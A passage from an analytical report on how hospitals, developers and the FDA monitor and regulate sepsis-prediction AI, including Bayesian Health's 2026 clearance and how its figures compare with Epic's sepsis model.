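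Saria and a postdoctoral researcher developed another method to detect new groups of patients, such as the first people with a new disease. Earlier methods assumed that nothing else about the patient population was changing, which is unrealistic because hospitals see different patients in summer and winter. The new method allows such ordinary changes but assumes that patients like the new group were rare before, which the researchers call the "scarcity of unicorns" assumption. Under that assumption, Saria said, they can guarantee detection and make it as early as possible. But the new patients have to look different in the data. If the hospital records only signs that the new disease shares with an old one, the method has little information to tell the two apart.

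Measuring outcomes is the most direct check, but also the slowest. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning sign, for example by checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts 5-day survival.

When performance drops, the right correction depends on the cause. Retraining makes sense if a new treatment has changed patients' risks. In the intensive care example, researchers fixed the problem by adjusting the data input. During the pandemic, Michigan turned the model off. Saria wants systems that can also retune themselves to maintain their expected performance. There is little evidence yet on how well these approaches work in hospitals. The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* calls the evidence on specific monitoring methods "sparse and heterogeneous".

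### When successful treatment makes a model look worse

A more basic problem with measuring outcomes is that when an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a model flags 400 patients, including 100 of the 125 who will develop sepsis unless treated early. The table shows how the model's measured performance changes if early treatment prevents some of those 100 cases.

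| | No cases prevented | 30 prevented | 90 prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 74% | 29% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 25% | 17.5% | 2.5% |

The model is equally good in all three columns, but it appears to perform worst where it helps most. Ansari, Baur and Admon warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) that hospitals could react by updating or abandoning a model that works. This risk is particularly serious for Saria's plan to correct models automatically. A system that retrained itself on the second column would learn that 30 patients who had needed treatment were never at risk. Her group's work on predicting risk under specified treatments addresses this problem in principle, if its assumptions hold.

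The problem is probably smaller for tools that detect sepsis than for tools that predict it well in advance. TREWS alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction appears, and by then treatment is more likely to prevent a death than to prevent the diagnosis.

One remedy is to withhold the alerts for a random sample of patients and measure the model's performance on them. This keeps the alerts from influencing the measurement, and it would also supply the randomized evidence on deaths that TREWS lacks. But Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts becomes ethically difficult once clinicians depend on the tool. Hospitals can track patient outcomes such as mortality without withholding alerts. However, mortality can stay the same because clinicians ignore a good model or have no effective treatment, and it can fall for unrelated reasons.

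A hospital could also add treatment to the model as another input. This works only if treated and untreated patients are otherwise comparable. They rarely are, because doctors treat the patients who look sickest. The model may then learn that treatment is a sign of high risk, which makes the problem worse. Other researchers have developed statistical tests that raise an alarm when performance changes, but these tests don't estimate how large the change is. In simulations, one of the tests became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more.

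Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the tool prevented and adding them back. They start with the effect of the treatment and multiply it by the change in how many patients receive it. Imagine that the hospital in the example has 10,000 patients, that the share receiving early treatment rises from 5 to 8 percent after the tool arrives, and that treatment lowers a patient's risk by 10 percentage points. The tool has then prevented 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 30 cases, and the hospital can recover the true figures:

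- Positive predictive value: (70 + 30) / 400 = 25 percent
- Sensitivity: (70 + 30) / (95 + 30) = 80 percent

In their simulations, the measured positive predictive value was off by about 65 percent of its true value when the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, but the corrected figures stayed close to the true value.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital thought that treatment lowered risk by 15 points instead of 10, it would add back 45 cases and calculate a positive predictive value of 29 percent. An error like that could hide a real decline. Nobody can fully test whether the estimate is free of confounding. The method also allows only one prediction per patient or hospital stay and assumes that the model influences clinicians only through its alerts. Epic's sepsis model rescores patients throughout their stay, so the method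 would need further work before a hospital could apply it to that model. For now, occasional random withholding, or a randomized rollout of each new version, would give more trustworthy results.

### Who should do the monitoring

Saria wants continuous monitoring, which she considers necessary for building trust, according to a podcast description from her investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The letter divides the work between hospitals and developers, with a hospital committee in charge. A developer can compare many hospitals, while each hospital knows its own patients and recent changes. But a company that monitors its own product has a reason to interpret bad results generously, so someone else should be able to check the results.

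Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner until early 2025, also wanted monitoring to be local and repeated. He told a conference that hospitals need to validate AI "in the situation in which it's being used", Axios reported in *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). With two FDA colleagues, he argued in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) that recurrent local monitoring should be central to developing health AI. But MedTech Dive quotes them as saying that neither developers nor clinicians are "fully equipped" for this monitoring and that it could be "beyond any current regulatory scheme".

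In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a report for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue for monitoring fewer tools. They would add surveillance only for devices that could seriously harm patients and that can produce different outputs from the same input. Some of these devices would be retested periodically, at increasing intervals if they proved stable. For others, hospitals would collect errors and safety problems from their records and pool the results in a registry. Existing safety reporting would cover all other devices.

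They make a good case on cost. Many hospitals can't hire the specialists that local testing requires, and if every hospital tests the same product separately, the total bill could exceed the cost of developing the product. A hospital working alone also has no clear way to warn others, a problem their registry would help to fix. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price makes the same complaint about the current system.

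The weak point in Coleman and Pencina's proposal is their definition of unpredictability, which leaves out much of dataset shift. The first Epic sepsis model used a fixed regression formula, which always gives the same output for the same input, and Michigan still had to switch it off. Retesting on the manufacturer's original data, which they suggest as a way to save money, wouldn't have caught the problem, because the formula would have passed again with the same score. They allow for further tests on hospitals' own data and count unrepresentative training data as a reason for more scrutiny. Existing safety reports are a poor substitute for testing because, as Price notes, errors by medical AI often go unnoticed.

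It makes sense to concentrate expensive monitoring on tools that could cause serious harm, but not to exempt a tool from monitoring because its outputs are consistent. Hospitals could automatically track inputs and alert rates for most tools at fairly low cost, and save chart reviews and randomized checks for the riskier ones. For sepsis alerts, this approach would be close to what Saria recommends.

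### Assurance laboratories

Saria has also backed a more centralized idea, a public-private network of laboratories to evaluate health AI. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed the network in JAMA, which published the paper online in December 2023. Saria is third of its nine authors, who include Michael Pencina, the co-author of the Paragon report. As Coleman and Pencina describe the plan, each laboratory would gather data from several health systems, run algorithms on the data and publish a performance report for possible buyers. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the authors suggested starting with a few laboratories and acknowledged alternatives, including local, commercial and government-run ones.

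Critics worried that large, wealthy health systems would dominate the network, or that big technology companies would judge their competitors' products. It was also unclear who would pay, since hospitals are short of money and developers' willingness to cover the cost was untested. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* notes problems with the alternatives: smaller hospitals lack the resources to run their own laboratories, and having large AI developers run them would be ethically awkward.

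Saria's own work on dataset shift suggests the most serious objection to the proposal, which is that a good result on national data doesn't show that a model will work at a particular hospital, or still work there next year. The proposal called for ongoing assessment, but most of the attention went to testing before use.

The Coalition for Health AI, on whose board Saria sits, expected the network to have about 30 laboratories within a year, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. But it took 16 months to certify the first provider, a partnership between the software company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, the partnership could test a model on nationally representative data but couldn't validate it for individual health systems. The coalition has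 since also worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, on certifying how health systems use AI.

### The JAMA Summit report

In October 2025, JAMA published *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues), a broader report from a meeting of researchers, companies and health systems. Its 51 authors include Saria and employees of Epic, Google and Microsoft, so its recommendations aren't necessarily her own views.

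The report mainly criticizes existing monitoring standards for covering safety and whether hospitals follow the right procedures, but not whether patients do better. Hospitals assume either that nobody needs to prove a benefit or that tests before launch have already proved it. The report also found no agreement on who is responsible for checking. Developers test what they need for regulators or for marketing, and many hospitals lack the money and expertise to do more.

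Angus and colleagues want developers, hospitals, regulators and patients to work together throughout a tool's life, and they call for faster evaluation methods. They suggest, for example, introducing a tool at different sites in random order. This would avoid much of the treatment problem, because it measures what happens to patients instead of how many alerts were right. It also fits Saria's call for cheaper trials in everyday care.

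They also propose a national network in which hospitals keep their own data but can take part in shared evaluations. The network would need federal support. They cite as precedent the $35 billion program that helped bring electronic records to more than 97 percent of US health systems within a decade.

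## What the FDA should review, and what its clearance shows

The FDA can require a company to test its software and keep monitoring it, but only if the software is legally a medical device. Many sepsis alerts reached hospitals without FDA review because their makers treated them as decision support software, some of which Congress had exempted. Bayesian Health's device went through review, and the FDA cleared it in April 2026 even though it had missed one of its study's targets.

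### How sepsis alerts avoided review

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, lists four conditions that exempt software must meet:

- It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
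- It gives health professionals recommendations, which the FDA takes to exclude a specific diagnosis or instruction.
- It lets them check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A sepsis tool that uses laboratory results and occasional vital signs need not process signals. Its maker could also argue that a risk score only informs a doctor, who examines the patient and decides for herself.

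The FDA rejected most of that argument in its September 2022 guidance. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. According to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* (2026), the CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance, arguing that it departed too far from the draft on which the public had commented. The FDA refused in January 2025.

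The stricter guidance didn't end the use of unreviewed tools. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, and Corso, Kim and colleagues argue in *Bridging the gap*, a Lancet Digital Health article, that ambiguous rules and light enforcement have kept existing practice in place. They write that hospitals know some of the software they use falls under the FDA's authority. MedCity News reported that Bayesian Health was the first company to get clearance for continuous AI monitoring of sepsis. If so, the hundreds of hospitals that had used Epic's model since 2018 did so without such a clearance. Bayesian Health's own software had also been in use for years before it was cleared.

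### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance. It dropped the statement about risk scores and said it wouldn't enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as cutting unnecessary regulation. The FDA didn't ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. They question whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental move toward deregulation.

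Covington's reading is the better one for sepsis alerts. The FDA still lists, as an example of a device, software that analyzes patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. Such an alert gives a specific diagnostic output. It also supports an urgent decision, so the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The new policy on single recommendations doesn't change this, because the software must still allow that check. The FDA adds that people over-rely on automated advice more when they are in a hurry, which is close to Saria's own concern. The agency reissued the guidance on January 29 with a minor correction and kept the sepsis example.

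The FDA's position is less clear on software that shows a risk score without an alarm. The FDA wouldn't regulate a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Most sepsis scores predict only a few hours ahead, so the FDA would appear to regulate them too, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that it hasn't said where the cutoff is.

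Saria's remarks to MedCity News in May 2026 don't address the January guidance. Her general position is hard to reconcile with any change that lets more untested software reach patients, but she could support lighter rules for low-risk tools without contradicting it.

### Clearance as "only the floor"

Saria told MedCity News that she considers FDA clearance "only the floor", though many people mistake it for "the ceiling". In her view, clearance helps build trust by showing that a tool works in different settings, but the tool still has to change what clinicians do. According to the reporter's paraphrase, she also wants equally rigorous checks on every AI product that influences a patient's treatment, including those that regulators never review. The article doesn't explain who would enforce that standard on companies that don't need clearance.

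The record of other AI devices strongly supports her view of FDA clearance as a minimum standard. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5 percent were linked to registered prospective trials. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) puts the share backed by randomized trials at under 2 percent.

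Saria ended her National Science Foundation lecture on November 7, 2024 (NSF, 2024) by calling for people to treat algorithms like prescription drugs. She admired how rigorously medical researchers test whether something works. Much AI safety research, she said, concerns alignment, meaning whether a highly capable system behaves in undesirable ways, such as taking control. She wants parallel work on reliability, meaning whether a system does what people expected in its intended real-world use. Regulators already weigh a product's risks against its benefits, and she thinks researchers can build on that approach. Epic's first sepsis model, which missed two in three septic patients, illustrates a problem of reliability rather than alignment.

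She presented this work as a way to speed up adoption. Earlier in the lecture she had cited the FDA's authorization of 500 or more AI devices as evidence that ideas were moving from the laboratory to patients. One example was a device that reads eye scans in a primary care office and detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Review may well speed adoption of such a device, because a doctor who can't interpret the scan herself needs some other reason to trust the result.

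The comparison with drugs fits Bayesian Health's clearance less well. The company had to show that its device was comparable to one already on the market, while the maker of a new drug normally has to show in trials that the drug benefits patients.

### The 2026 clearance

The company used the 510(k) route, which lets it sell a device that the FDA finds "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold. This decision is called a clearance and differs from the approval that high-risk devices need. The FDA received the application in March 2025 and cleared the device on April 30, 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

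The comparison device was Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. It gives one risk score, based on up to 22 measurements, after a clinician has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. Bayesian Health's device uses 115 inputs, updates within an hour of new data and covers adult patients throughout a hospital stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. In its summary, published with the clearance letter by the FDA (2026), Bayesian Health states that these differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. This is a generous reading, because monitoring everyone can cause false alarms for patients nobody suspects of having sepsis, a risk the ImmunoScore doesn't carry.

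The study behind the clearance covered 7,732 encounters (emergency visits or admissions) at four hospitals. A computer first identified the encounters with no signs of infection and organ dysfunction. Physicians then judged the rest without seeing the computer's classification, and also checked a sample of those it had ruled out.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target for lower bound |
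|---|---|---|---|
| Septic encounters flagged within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2–84.6% | Above 80% |
| Non-septic encounters never flagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8–90.2% | Above 80% |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0–13.2% | None stated |

The device easily met its target for patients without sepsis but missed its target for patients with sepsis. To meet the second target, by the standard formula, it would have needed to catch about 198 of the 233 septic encounters, 13 more than it did. The FDA cleared it anyway on "the totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual flags. The summary's main explanation is that only about 3 percent of these patients had sepsis, a smaller share than among patients tested with the ImmunoScore. That helps explain why so few flags were correct, but not why the device missed a fifth of the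 septic patients.

It is also hard to tell from the 79.4 percent how early the device detects sepsis, because a flag counted as correct if it came up to 24 hours before or after onset. The summary doesn't give the share of flags that came before onset, or before a clinician had started treatment. The device's inputs include medications and requests for specialist consultations, so its flags could partly reflect what clinicians already suspected, as those of Epic's first model did. Saria's laboratory has developed methods to prevent this, but the summary reports no test of whether they worked here.

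The company also tested how the device handles missing inputs and measurement errors, problems that Saria has long emphasized, but the summary gives no figures for those tests. The company found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity. With only 233 septic encounters divided among the groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It didn't measure deaths or any other patient outcome.

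### Required controls and the monitoring plan

After clearance, the company must register the device, label it truthfully, report harmful incidents and run a quality system that includes correcting faults. Sepsis software must also meet special controls, which are extra requirements for its class of device. The clearance letter and summary refer to these controls without listing them.

Bayesian Health also prepared a plan to monitor the device for as long as it is on the market. The company is to collect data, track performance by encounter and by flag, investigate any decline, correct it if necessary, and tell users how the device is performing. The plan closely matches what Saria has asked of other developers.

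But the public summary leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the plan. It doesn't specify how large a decline would trigger action, how often the company will check, or who will decide which patients really had sepsis. It also doesn't explain how the company will tell a failing alert from a successful one that prevented the illness it predicted.

The FDA didn't authorize a predetermined change control plan, which would have given the company advance permission for specified updates to the device. A significant change to the model may therefore need a new application. This makes Saria's idea of systems that retune themselves harder to put into practice, at least for this product, but it also protects hospitals from a retrained model that nobody outside the company has examined.

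### A comparison with Epic's model

The summary's 11.7 percent can't be compared directly with the 12 percent positive predictive value that the University of Michigan found for Epic's first model in 2021. Michigan's figure counts hospitalizations, while the summary's counts individual flags, and sepsis was more than twice as common among Michigan's patients.

For a fairer comparison, the table counts encounters in both cases and applies each tool's reported rates to 10,000 patients, assuming that 3 percent have sepsis. It includes the second version of Epic's model, which later caught about 60 percent of septic patients at Michigan and flagged about 17 percent of patients without sepsis.

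| Among 10,000 patients, 300 with sepsis | Epic, first version | Epic, second version | Bayesian Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 99 | 180 | 238 |
| Other patients flagged | 1,649 | 1,649 | 1,014 |
| Positive predictive value | 6% | 10% | 19% |

On these figures, Bayesian Health's device catches more septic patients than either version and raises fewer false alarms. The device can flag the same patient repeatedly, and when each flag counts separately, the share that are correct falls from 19 percent to 11.7 percent. It produced 221 correct flags across 185 septic encounters, an average of about 1.2 each, and 1,674 wrong flags, mostly or entirely on 784 non-septic encounters, an average of up to 2.1 each. A nurse who responds to every flag would see seven to eight wrong ones for each correct one.

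The comparison is only rough, because the studies defined sepsis differently and took place at different hospitals. Bayesian Health could count flags that came after onset, while the 2021 Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. The later Michigan study excluded many patients who were septic almost on arrival. Sensitivity and false alarm rates can also change with the mix of patients, so a tool tested where 7 percent of patients have sepsis may perform differently where 3 percent do. A proper comparison would run both products on the same patients, as Wong and colleagues did with the two versions of Epic's model.

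### Lighter rules, disclosure or more research

The case for lighter rules is that patients can die because of delays. If a good alert lowered sepsis mortality by one percentage point, a hospital group that treats 5,000 septic patients a year would have about 50 more deaths for each year it had to wait. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) argues that the FDA's approach could let patients abroad benefit from clinical AI before Americans do. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, fears that nearly any AI tool built into medical records software could become a regulated device. HealthExec's *Gottlieb* describes a proposal in which the FDA would set criteria for designing and validating such tools, let companies that meet them start selling, and then use real-world evidence to check that the tools improve medical decisions.

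Gottlieb's proposal could work well for tools whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct. It is riskier for sepsis, because a missed case can be fatal without anyone realizing that the software should have caught it. Epic's first model spread to hundreds of hospitals in the three years before the Michigan team published its results, and the proposal would depend on someone collecting such evidence much sooner. Bayesian Health's experience also weakens the argument about delay, since hospitals were using its software before the clearance. But they could do so partly because enforcement was light, and a new company can't safely count on light enforcement.

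Corso and her colleagues, who include the MIT computer scientist Regina Barzilay, propose public disclosure of decision support software, structured talks between companies and the FDA, and updated guidance that matches oversight to risk. They are asking for less than FDA review of every tool, and disclosure would fill part of the gap in Saria's position. If hospitals and outside researchers knew which tools were in use, they could scrutinize the ones that never go to the FDA. Disclosure won't help much, though, if a company publishes only a product's name and purpose. Buyers also need to know how the product performed, on which patients and by what definition of sepsis.

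Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, instead accept that the FDA has stepped back and want independent researchers to study what follows. They worry mainly about AI that acts on its own, such as a chatbot that renews prescriptions under a pilot program in Utah. Doctors step in only when such a system recognizes that it needs help, and Goodman and Morgan think current AI is poor at that. They also want research on how AI should pass information to doctors, including how much to show and in what form. The same question applies to sepsis alerts on a smaller scale.

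Their proposals include large pragmatic trials that track patient outcomes, which Saria also favors. They add that companies hold much of the data and would have to share it voluntarily. Research can reveal problems that a review before sale would miss, but it can't replace regulation, because researchers can't order a company to withdraw a dangerous product.

### Saria's stake in stricter rules

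Saria's company, Bayesian Health, could gain from the scrutiny she recommends. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that FDA rules are creating barriers to entry in medical AI and concentrating the market. Bayesian Health spent years working with the FDA, according to MedCity News, and now has a clearance to show to hospitals. If hospitals start to insist on clearance, small companies and hospitals that build their own tools may struggle to compete. Epic, which Saria criticizes by implication, is large enough to pay for a review, so the cost would fall hardest on smaller companies.

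Bayesian Health announced in September 2026 that Medicare would make an add-on payment for its device, which gives hospitals a financial reason to choose it. Medicare can approve such a payment without judging that the product helps patients. Under an alternative pathway, a device with the FDA's Breakthrough designation only had to be costly enough to qualify, because Medicare accepted the designation in place of proof that the device was new and substantially improved care. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) reports that Medicare is now abolishing this pathway. The NSF's description of Saria's lecture mentions Breakthrough status in connection with the TREWS studies, so the company may have used this pathway. If it did, the payment adds no evidence about the device's effect on deaths.

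The 510(k) system also limits the company's advantage. Bayesian Health got its clearance by comparing its device with the ImmunoScore. Competitors can now compare their devices with Bayesian Health's in the same way, which makes clearance somewhat easier for them.

Saria has a financial interest in her position, but the main evidence for it comes from people with no share in her company, Bayesian Health. Michigan's 2021 study, its hospital's decision to switch off Epic's model during COVID-19, and later tests by Wong and colleagues justify testing and monitoring sepsis software. They don't show that FDA clearance is the best way to ensure either. The claim that Saria's product saves lives still rests largely on studies by her group.

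The conflict matters most where the public has to rely on the company's own claims. Bayesian Health could help by publishing the thresholds in its monitoring plan and each hospital's results, including any decline in performance. Saria could then ask Epic to do the same without asking for a rule that favors companies with a clearance.
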